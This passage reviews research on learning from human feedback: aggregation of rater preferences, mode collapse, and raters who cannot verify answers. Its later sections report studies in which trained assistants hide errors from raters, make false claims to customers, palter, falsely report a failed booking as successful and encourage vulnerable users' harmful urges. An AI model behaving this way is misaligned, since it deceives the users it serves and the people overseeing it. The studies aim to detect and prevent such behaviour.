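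Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, start from a more hopeful assumption. If people choose less consistently when they care less, their choices contain some information about strength of feeling. Let u(A) be the benefit someone gets from response A, between 0 and 1. The chance that this person picks A over B is

P = σ(k · (u(A) − u(B)))

where k measures how decisively people choose. (Gölz and colleagues write β for k, but it describes the raters and has nothing to do with optimization pressure.) At k = 5, someone who finds A perfect and B worthless picks A 99.3% of the time.

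They define distortion as the highest average benefit a model could have provided, divided by the average benefit that the trained model provides, for the population where this ratio is worst. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get about 40% of the benefit they could have had.

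The proof describes a population in which a small minority gets the full benefit from one response and nothing from the rest. Everyone else slightly prefers any other response to that one. If the minority is the right size, every comparison comes out 50–50. The ratings would be the same if a different response were the valuable one, so a training method can do no better than choosing at random.

Standard reward learning does worse than this limit. Without a penalty for drift, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 at k = 5. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially with k. Suppose raters mostly compared A and B with a third response, C, that the language model hardly ever writes. The fitted scores then reflect how A and B do against C, and may rank A and B in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the model from producing much of C, so the choice between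 A and B is the one that matters. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the distortion can be this severe when the compared responses come from the starting model, as is roughly the case when developers buy ratings in rounds.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains a model to win as many comparisons as it can against the strongest opponent that the same limit on drift allows. Its distortion never exceeds the bound of about 2.5 at k = 5, no matter how the developer chose the pairs. These guarantees cover the worst possible population and don't measure how much benefit real users lose.

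### When everyone agrees and the scores don't

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two conditions, or axioms, from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking. In the earlier example, that ranking is A, B, C. A reward model that is free to give any score satisfies Pareto optimality but, as the example shows, can fail pairwise majority consistency.

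Real reward models can't choose each response's score entirely independently, because they also have to score responses nobody rated. Ge and colleagues study models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, which limits the rankings they can produce. If length were the only feature, such a model could rank the longest or the shortest response first but never one in between, even if all raters preferred it.

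Their theorem doesn't depend on cases like that, since they assume that a weighted sum can represent each rater's own ranking exactly. Even then, fitting one set of weights to everyone's comparisons can violate both conditions. The model may give the lower score to a response that every rater preferred, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons put this pair in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both conditions, but it fills the ranking one place at a time, which is very different from how developers train reward models.

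Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a correctable error in the proof that doesn't affect the conclusion. They also cite a 2026 result that somewhat more flexible formulas fail too. In that work, balanced comparisons restored the Pareto condition but not majority consistency. Their own training method penalizes violations directly, and on a real dataset with individual raters' labels it produced 16% fewer violations than the usual Bradley–Terry fit. How often a large commercial reward model contradicts unanimous raters is unknown. Such models learn their own features, so they are much more flexible than the models the theorem covers.

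### Modelling the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores, to keep some of the disagreement between raters. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and left out the labels showing which quality each comparison judged. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

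| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, used without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Knowing the spread helped only when the developer also adopted a cautious rule for using it. With that rule, an answer that was very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other no longer scored well. The same caution could be a drawback on contested subjects, where it would count against any answer that a few people strongly dislike.

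Methods of this kind work better with more than one judgement per response. Xu and colleagues urge developers to publish each rater's label instead of a consensus. They cite a study of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. They acknowledge that preserving disagreement costs more.

### Personal models and group weights

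A developer could avoid averaging by learning a separate reward model for each user. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which predicting each annotator's labels worked better than predicting the majority's. In one, a model given a few of each person's labels on highly controversial texts significantly outperformed a general model. These studies show that individual differences can be learned, but they did not train an assistant, so they don't show whether people would be better off with one trained on those differences.

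Personal reward models call for caution because they could learn that their users enjoy being agreed with. In the sycophancy tests described earlier, even a short description of the user made models agree more. An assistant's answers also affect people other than its user. Ouyang and colleagues raised the idea of separate models for groups with different values, but noted that these could still affect the wider society, and that somebody would have to decide which groups get one.

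Asking a language model to judge as a member of a group would be cheaper than recruiting people. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by having 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. With no group specified, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Naming a group tended to bring their ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness.

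*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result by asking a different question. Its models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, instead of role-playing. For women, one estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. An average of so few labels is noisy, so a slightly biased but steady estimate can be closer to the group's average. The two studies also looked at different groups, and Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no default gap between men and women. Amin and colleagues expect worse estimates for small or very specific groups, and say people remain essential where participation itself matters.

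Developers can also give some raters more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggested this for text that particularly affects a minority. In the example with three responses, counting each rater in the 40% group twice would give that group 57% of the votes, and B would beat A outright. A method called MaxMin-RLHF goes further and trains the model for whichever group it serves worst. With either approach, the result depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. Weighting by ethnicity does not help a minority whose members share an outlook but no recorded characteristic. Protecting the worst-served group can also give a small group considerable power over everyone else.

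### Public input and the test of truth

Instead of rating responses, the public could help choose the principles a model should follow. Anthropic tried a version of this in its 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI. But what people say they want in general may not match how they rate responses. In PRISM, what participants said mattered to them correlated only weakly with how they later judged the conversations, although Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may partly explain this. Participants mostly agreed that assistants should be factual and helpful, but were far more divided on whether an assistant should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100.

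Principles also have to be combined. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by aggregating preferences, and that someone must still use judgment when its principles conflict. Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, which issue one binding decision but publish dissenting opinions alongside it. They also mention an experiment in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by drafting statements from members' written views.

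The post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* considers letting whole communities continually correct their own models, with some influence from humanity at large. The author, who describes the post as unresearched notes, fears that such models would treat a belief as true because most people hold it, and would discourage people from developing unpopular ideas.

As a workaround, the author proposes rewarding a model for how it handles disagreement instead of which side it takes. Raters would penalize it for failing to mention that a claim is controversial, or for ignoring the opposing view. Someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong could still ask the model to reason from that premise without having to defend it each time. A commenter replied that training could stick to values nearly everyone shares, such as not wanting humanity to become extinct. The author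 agreed this was practical, but said even widely shared values are still particular values, and developers should admit that.

The workaround suits moral questions better than factual ones. If most raters believe antibiotics cure colds, a model trained this way might describe the correct answer as controversial. Recruiting more raters who share the misconception would only make the error look better supported.

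## Why rated models give more uniform answers

Averaging hides disagreement among raters, but training on ratings can also narrow what the model writes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and each time tells the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse" because the model keeps returning to the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

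Two mechanisms could make rated models' answers more uniform. Optimization enlarges differences in score, so the top-scoring answer can crowd out the others even when the ratings are unbiased. Raters may also prefer familiar text, which the base model was already likely to write.

### Wording, ideas and viewpoints

Output variety is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Ten speeches about closing a bridge to cars could share hardly any phrases and make ten different arguments, yet all support the closure. Variety in wording, ideas and viewpoints therefore requires separate measures.

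Researchers can measure how varied the wording is in a set of answers by counting the distinct sequences of one to five words, correcting for length because short answers otherwise look more varied.

For ideas, they can label the main idea of each answer and calculate

effective number of ideas = exp(−sum of p · ln p)

where p is the share of answers that contain an idea. Four equally common ideas give 4. If one idea takes 85% of the answers and three others take 5% each, the result is only 1.8. A cheaper method compares the answers' embeddings. Their cosine similarity is 1 for identical answers and close to 0 for unrelated ones, but it also rises when answers merely share a topic or a style.

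For viewpoints, each answer can be labelled by its stance. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses the labels "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

### How optimization narrows the output

High optimization pressure can make a less popular answer rare even when the ratings contain no error, as in the earlier example where 75% of raters preferred A. It can also make some equally good answers rare, because they keep their original relative odds only if their scores are equal, and a reward model rarely scores ten different texts identically. Suppose the ten are equally common and the reward model mistakenly gives one of them an extra 0.5 points. At β = 4, that answer's share rises from 10% to 45%. Best-of-N selection can have a stronger effect because it picks the top-scoring answer however small its lead. With 16 draws, that answer wins whenever it appears at least once, which happens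 81% of the time.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models score answers that people like about equally. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores correlated less with average human ratings among responses of similar quality than across the whole set. The team concludes that reward models fail to identify when several answers are equally good. However, the correlation would be lower among similar responses even for an accurate reward model, because the small differences between their average ratings are partly chance. The result is consistent with reward models breaking ties arbitrarily, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

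### Whether raters prefer familiar text

Typicality bias is a preference for familiar, predictable text over equally good text that is less typical. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily read statements as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters' choices reflect this tendency, and write a response's score as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_base(y)

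Here r_true(y) is the response's real quality, π_base(y) is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this score into the solution for the trained model gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true(y))

If α is positive, the exponent on the base model's probability is greater than one, so among equally good answers, training favors the ones the base model already gave most often. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With αβ = 2, training changes these shares to 78%, 17% and 5%.

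To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured how typical each response was by its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 and GLM 4.5.

The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using Llama and 0.65 using GLM. A response's chance of being rated higher rose by 17–19 percentage points as the gap in typicality went from one standard deviation below its average to one above. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

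Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clear, relevant answer is both more helpful and easier to predict than a muddled one, so some of the apparent bias may be a preference for good writing.

Putting the test's weight directly into the formula would also overstate the effect, because the formula uses the probability of the whole response, whereas the test used an average per token. For a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. At β = 4, the exponent would then be about 1.02 instead of 3.3. The bias could still matter in individual cases. If one of two equally good answers has an average log-probability 0.5 higher than the other's, its score rises by about 0.29, and training at β = 4 roughly triples its odds. Typicality bias is therefore a plausible contributor to mode collapse, but the test doesn't establish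 that it is the main one.

### Variety at each stage of training

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 selection and RLHF for summarizing Reddit posts. They used a version of LLaMA that is now obsolete. To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

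The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 selection did not reduce variety in wording or meaning, even though it also relied on a reward model, so the reward model's scoring can't fully explain why RLHF did.

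However, RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning when GPT-4 was the judge, both on familiar material and on material unlike the training data, such as news articles. In a separate test on following instructions, its lead was largest on unfamiliar tasks with several steps.

A stronger penalty for drift reduced both quality and variety. This conflicts with the exponential formula, under which the penalty should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point. The team also found no meaningful difference in variety between the models trained to follow instructions, although its measures were designed for shorter texts.

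Those experiments did not measure the base model's variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with versions post-trained in different ways. Two of the tasks were games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent could see the probability the model gave to each move and chose the best reply. The table shows results for models with 70 billion parameters; Tulu is a published post-training recipe.

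| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (points) | Hide-and-seek, rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | 31.0% |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | about 86% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model more predictable, and the version with preference training was even more predictable. Imitating chosen examples can therefore reduce variety before anyone compares two answers.

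When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people often do. Meta's version chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7, but only slightly more often than any other number. All eleven numbers are equally good answers, so accurate scores would not have changed this slight preference. The increase fits typicality bias better, though it was already visible after supervised fine-tuning.

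The base model also wrote the most original poems, according to people who compared them in pairs. The contests covered four topics, with five poems from each of three models. On every topic, a base-model poem won for originality and a poem from a post-trained model won for pleasantness. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Preferences like these would train a model to write pleasant, conventional verse. The sample was small, though, and one base-model poem won a contest for overall preference.

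### Do different models converge?

If every assistant gives similar answers, switching to a competitor won't bring much variety. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts from real users to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. They report detailed results for 25 of them. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. Average similarity between the answers of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The team calls this convergence the Artificial Hivemind.

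These numbers are less striking against a better baseline than the team's, which was the similarity of 0.1–0.2 between answers to unrelated prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original answers and found that two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs of answers to the same prompt in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

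The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. The original paper described two visible groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled those answers by content, 90% used the river and 3% used weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. The answers were strongly concentrated, though people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team had a reliable sample of human answers, so it is unclear whether the models' answers are less varied than people's would be.

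It is also unclear how much of the convergence comes from ratings. Companies may train on similar text or on one another's outputs, and Jiang and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

### Recovering variety with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no further training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but the most likely reply to a request for a distribution should contain a range of jokes. The user or a program can then pick one at random.

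The table shows variety scores averaged over the models in the study. A score is 100 times one minus the average similarity between answers.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for between 59% and 89% of the improvement, depending on the task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. The extra variety can also lower quality. An AI judge rated the poems about the same as before, but its average rating of the stories fell from 59.3 to 56.5.

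Even so, the result shows that training had not removed the other jokes. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

Rewording a request for a single answer may do less. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made its metaphors much more varied by embedding measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

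### Standing in for varied people

Researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, patients and students, and companies use them to simulate customers when testing products. A simulation of 1,000 voters is of little use if the voters all give the same answers, in the polite style of an AI assistant.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many simulations fail because they use an assistant to play a person when a base model would be a better choice. Kang writes that post-training suppresses much of the ambiguity and variation in how real people behave. Across several collections of conversations, base models predicted what people said better than assistants did and preserved more variety in wording and meaning. This agrees with the evidence mentioned earlier that post-training makes models less human-like in psychological experiments.

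To simulate particular kinds of people, Kang has a base model write life stories in response to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". A program matches the stories to the demographics of a real sample, and the base model then answers a survey as each story's narrator. On Pew Research Center surveys, these answers were closer to the real distribution of opinion than those from earlier ways of assigning personas, including for under-represented groups. Kang also tried having a base model write drafts and an assistant model reject the incoherent ones.

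Assistants can do better with the right prompt, such as verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested this method in simulated conversations where one person tries to persuade another to give money to a charity. It brought the simulated donations closer to what people had given, and GPT-4.1 using it matched a smaller model that the team had trained specifically on such conversations.

Further training can help too, if the feedback rewards realism. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, object that a score of 0.6 doesn't show why a simulated user was too polite. In their method, an AI judge criticizes a response, the model writes another using the criticism, and training uses both. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GPT-5.4 on six of ten tasks, and its average score rose from 0.533 before training to 0.726. But ordinary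 training on scores raised the average to 0.678, so the lack of explanations accounts for only part of the problem. What the scores reward seems to matter more. Most of the tasks tested whether a model could play one person well or work out what people believe, and a model could do both without reproducing the differences among people in a population.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, with some models and datasets, simulated answers vary too much instead of too little.

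### When less variety is no loss

Some of the lost variety may have moved inside individual answers. Suppose half of a base model's answers about the bridge support the closure and half oppose it, while an assistant always presents both sides. The effective number of stances falls from two to one, but each reader now learns about both sides. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* uses the term Overton pluralism for covering the range of reasonable views within a single response. Distributional pluralism means expressing those views in separate responses, in the right proportions.

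This is a good defence of assistants that answer contested questions, because most users ask once and never see the other answers the model might have given. It holds only if the longer answer includes the views that would otherwise have appeared in separate answers. It doesn't apply to requests for a random number. Longer answers of this kind also make simulations of voters worse, since real voters seldom answer a survey by summarizing the debate.

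A base model that wanders off the subject or writes nonsense will also score well on many measures of variety. A 2024 study cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that sampling less probable words increased incoherence more than novelty.

When a question has only one right answer, users should want uniform answers. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine doesn't benefit from a wide range of replies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that after preference training, models' answers to 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions all had essentially the same meaning. The paper treats this as a sign of collapse, but TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and a truthful model should give the same answer each time. The percentage doesn't show whether the models repeated the truth or the misconception.

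Variety can still be useful in subjects with right answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 maths problems, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to them. The trained model scored 26.1% on maths tests when GPT-4.1 had written the problems one at a time, slightly below the 27.2% it scored without the extra training. It scored 32.7% when GPT-4.1 had used verbalized sampling, which produced more varied problems.

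## When raters cannot check the answer

Even when a question has one right answer, a rating measures how good a response seems to the rater at the time. It reflects how good the response actually is only as far as she can judge.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer says they are, and the other warns of a dangerous interaction. Both are clear and explain their reasoning. The rater reads them carefully, decides that the first is 70% likely to be right, and chooses it. If the warning was correct, the preference data contains a mistake, and the reward model will be trained on it.

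The rater in this example is fair and careful, and she makes this mistake because she lacks information. Adding raters who know as little as she does wouldn't help. The developer needs to hire a pharmacist or give the raters a way to look up drug interactions. A biased rater, by contrast, gives weight to something that shouldn't count, and a developer can correct for that or hire different raters. Bias and lack of information often occur together, because people who can't check an answer may rely on signs such as confident wording.

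### A rater who sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when raters see only part of what an AI system did. They assume that a rater considers everything that could have happened, given what she sees, and averages over the possibilities:

apparent value = sum of (probability the rater gives to each possibility) × (its true value)

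In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a computer and then tries to install a program called CUDA. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the assistant tries to install CUDA and fails, the total is −4. Hiding the failure carries an extra penalty, set here at 5 points, which makes the total −9.

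When CUDA fails openly, the rater sees the error and scores the work at −4. When it fails silently, the log mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing them. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, the apparent value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1

To raters, the hidden failure looks three points better than an open one, although it is five points worse. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so training favours an assistant that always suppresses them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

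A more suspicious rater causes a different problem. If she thinks a hidden failure is 60% likely, she scores a log that mentions only the drivers at −5, so hiding errors no longer helps the assistant. But suppose CUDA has only a one-in-five chance of installing. Stopping after the drivers is then the best choice, because it is worth 1 point and an open attempt is worth −1 on average. The rater still scores the drivers-only log at −5 and the open attempt at −1, so training pushes the assistant towards an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the assistant does worse work to make a better impression.

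"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) proves that when the best behaviour isn't the behaviour that looks best to raters, training must produce deceptive inflation (making performance look better than it is), overjustification (giving up some real performance to make good work more visible), or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same log. The result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO).

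A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved would avoid these rating mistakes. Once the assistant always suppresses errors, she would infer from a log that mentions only the drivers that CUDA had failed, and would score it at −9. But real raters can't inspect the assistant, and training keeps changing it.

A developer who knew what raters believed could allow for those beliefs when training the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong action, and it led to the best action in three. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best action, even with a correct account of the rater's beliefs.

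### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. They used 7-billion-parameter models, which are now obsolete. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

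For the reading task, the team trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
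|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators found the trained reading model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, so they hadn't become careless.

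In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious flaws in the study after examining its code. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and in about 87% of examples the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. The software also truncated about 30% of the programming problems.

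They repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also used the newer Llama 3.1 and made a few other changes. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other two set-ups. Wen's team told them that the missing text was deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

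The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Together, the two studies suggest that it matters whether the scorer can check the answer. Higher scores brought more correct answers only when the reward model could see the passage. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

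### Ratings given before the outcome is known

A rater may also have to judge advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. Her rating then depends on a prediction, which the advice can influence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop where the assistant knew the products' features and the customer didn't.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant tells her there are none, she buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it claims that one model has 8K and she is 90% sure this is true, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She would rate the false answer higher, although the purchase is actually worth −1.

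In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a likely outcome before giving a rating. After a simulated customer makes a decision, a language model works out whether the product meets the customer's needs. This model's input excludes the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

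Another language model supplied the training ratings, so the training shows how the method works but not how human raters would respond to it. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of customers' decisions became negative, whereas both rose with simulated outcomes.

The team then gave each of 200 people a shopping requirement and had them use one of two versions of Llama 3. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

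| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to reject the version that led most of its users to regret their decisions.

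Hindsight was easy to provide here because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Advice about a career or a long illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and any simulated outcome is a guess. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

### Indifference to truth

The same researchers used the shop again in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it.

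To measure this in a language model, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about a product and recorded the probability p that it gave to a statement being true. They then recorded what it claimed to a customer, with y = 1 for a claim that the statement was true and y = 0 for a claim that it was false. The Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is near 1 when the model's claims are unrelated to those probabilities. It is near 0 when the claims follow them closely or consistently contradict them, as a liar's would. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

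The next table shows how often Llama 3 told customers that a product had the feature they wanted, before and after RLHF.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information was missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's claims changed much more than the probabilities it gave when asked directly. This suggests training changed what it told customers more than its ability to read the product information.

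Training also made the model more likely to palter, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, an adviser might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering lowered the value of customers' decisions by an average of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it. A rater who checked every sentence could still miss the paltering, because each sentence would be true.

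These results don't independently confirm the earlier study, because the team reused the models it had trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the frequency of paltering and three other kinds of misleading language rose by only 8–10%. People also often disagreed about which responses were misleading in these ways. The shop experiment shows how much rewarding satisfaction can change a small model's behavior, but not how often commercial assistants behave like this.

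### Training on users' own approval

Feedback from a product's users costs little to collect, and the GPT-4o rollback described earlier shows that developers train on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training could produce. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained an early, safety-trained version of Llama 3 on these ratings over several rounds.

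In one test, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error. The user couldn't see the error, so she couldn't check what the assistant told her, and she tended to give a thumbs-down when it reported the error. After training on these ratings, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

In another test, users described urges such as taking drugs or stealing. When only 2% of the users were easily influenced people who approved of encouragement, the model learned to encourage them to act on their urges while still giving the other users sensible advice. The formula for the trained model applies to each prompt separately, so good ratings from the other 98% may not protect someone whose prompt reveals that she is easily influenced. The pattern also appeared when the prompts didn't directly describe the easily influenced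 users as gullible.

Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tests. In the booking test, however, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none for the model that targeted 2% of users.

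The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers instructed some of them to approve of harmful replies. It shows that training on a small group's ratings can make a model behave harmfully towards that group, but not how often this happens in deployed products. Ratings from paid contractors carry less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. The model can still learn whatever misleads contractors on average.

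### Whether AI help extends what raters can judge

One response to these problems is to give raters an AI critic that points out errors they would miss. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. If the person adds nothing, the rating mostly reflects the critic's judgment.

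Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, got a better result by choosing when to involve people and what to show them. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

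Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters also saw the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found. Showing them its verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on it too much. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

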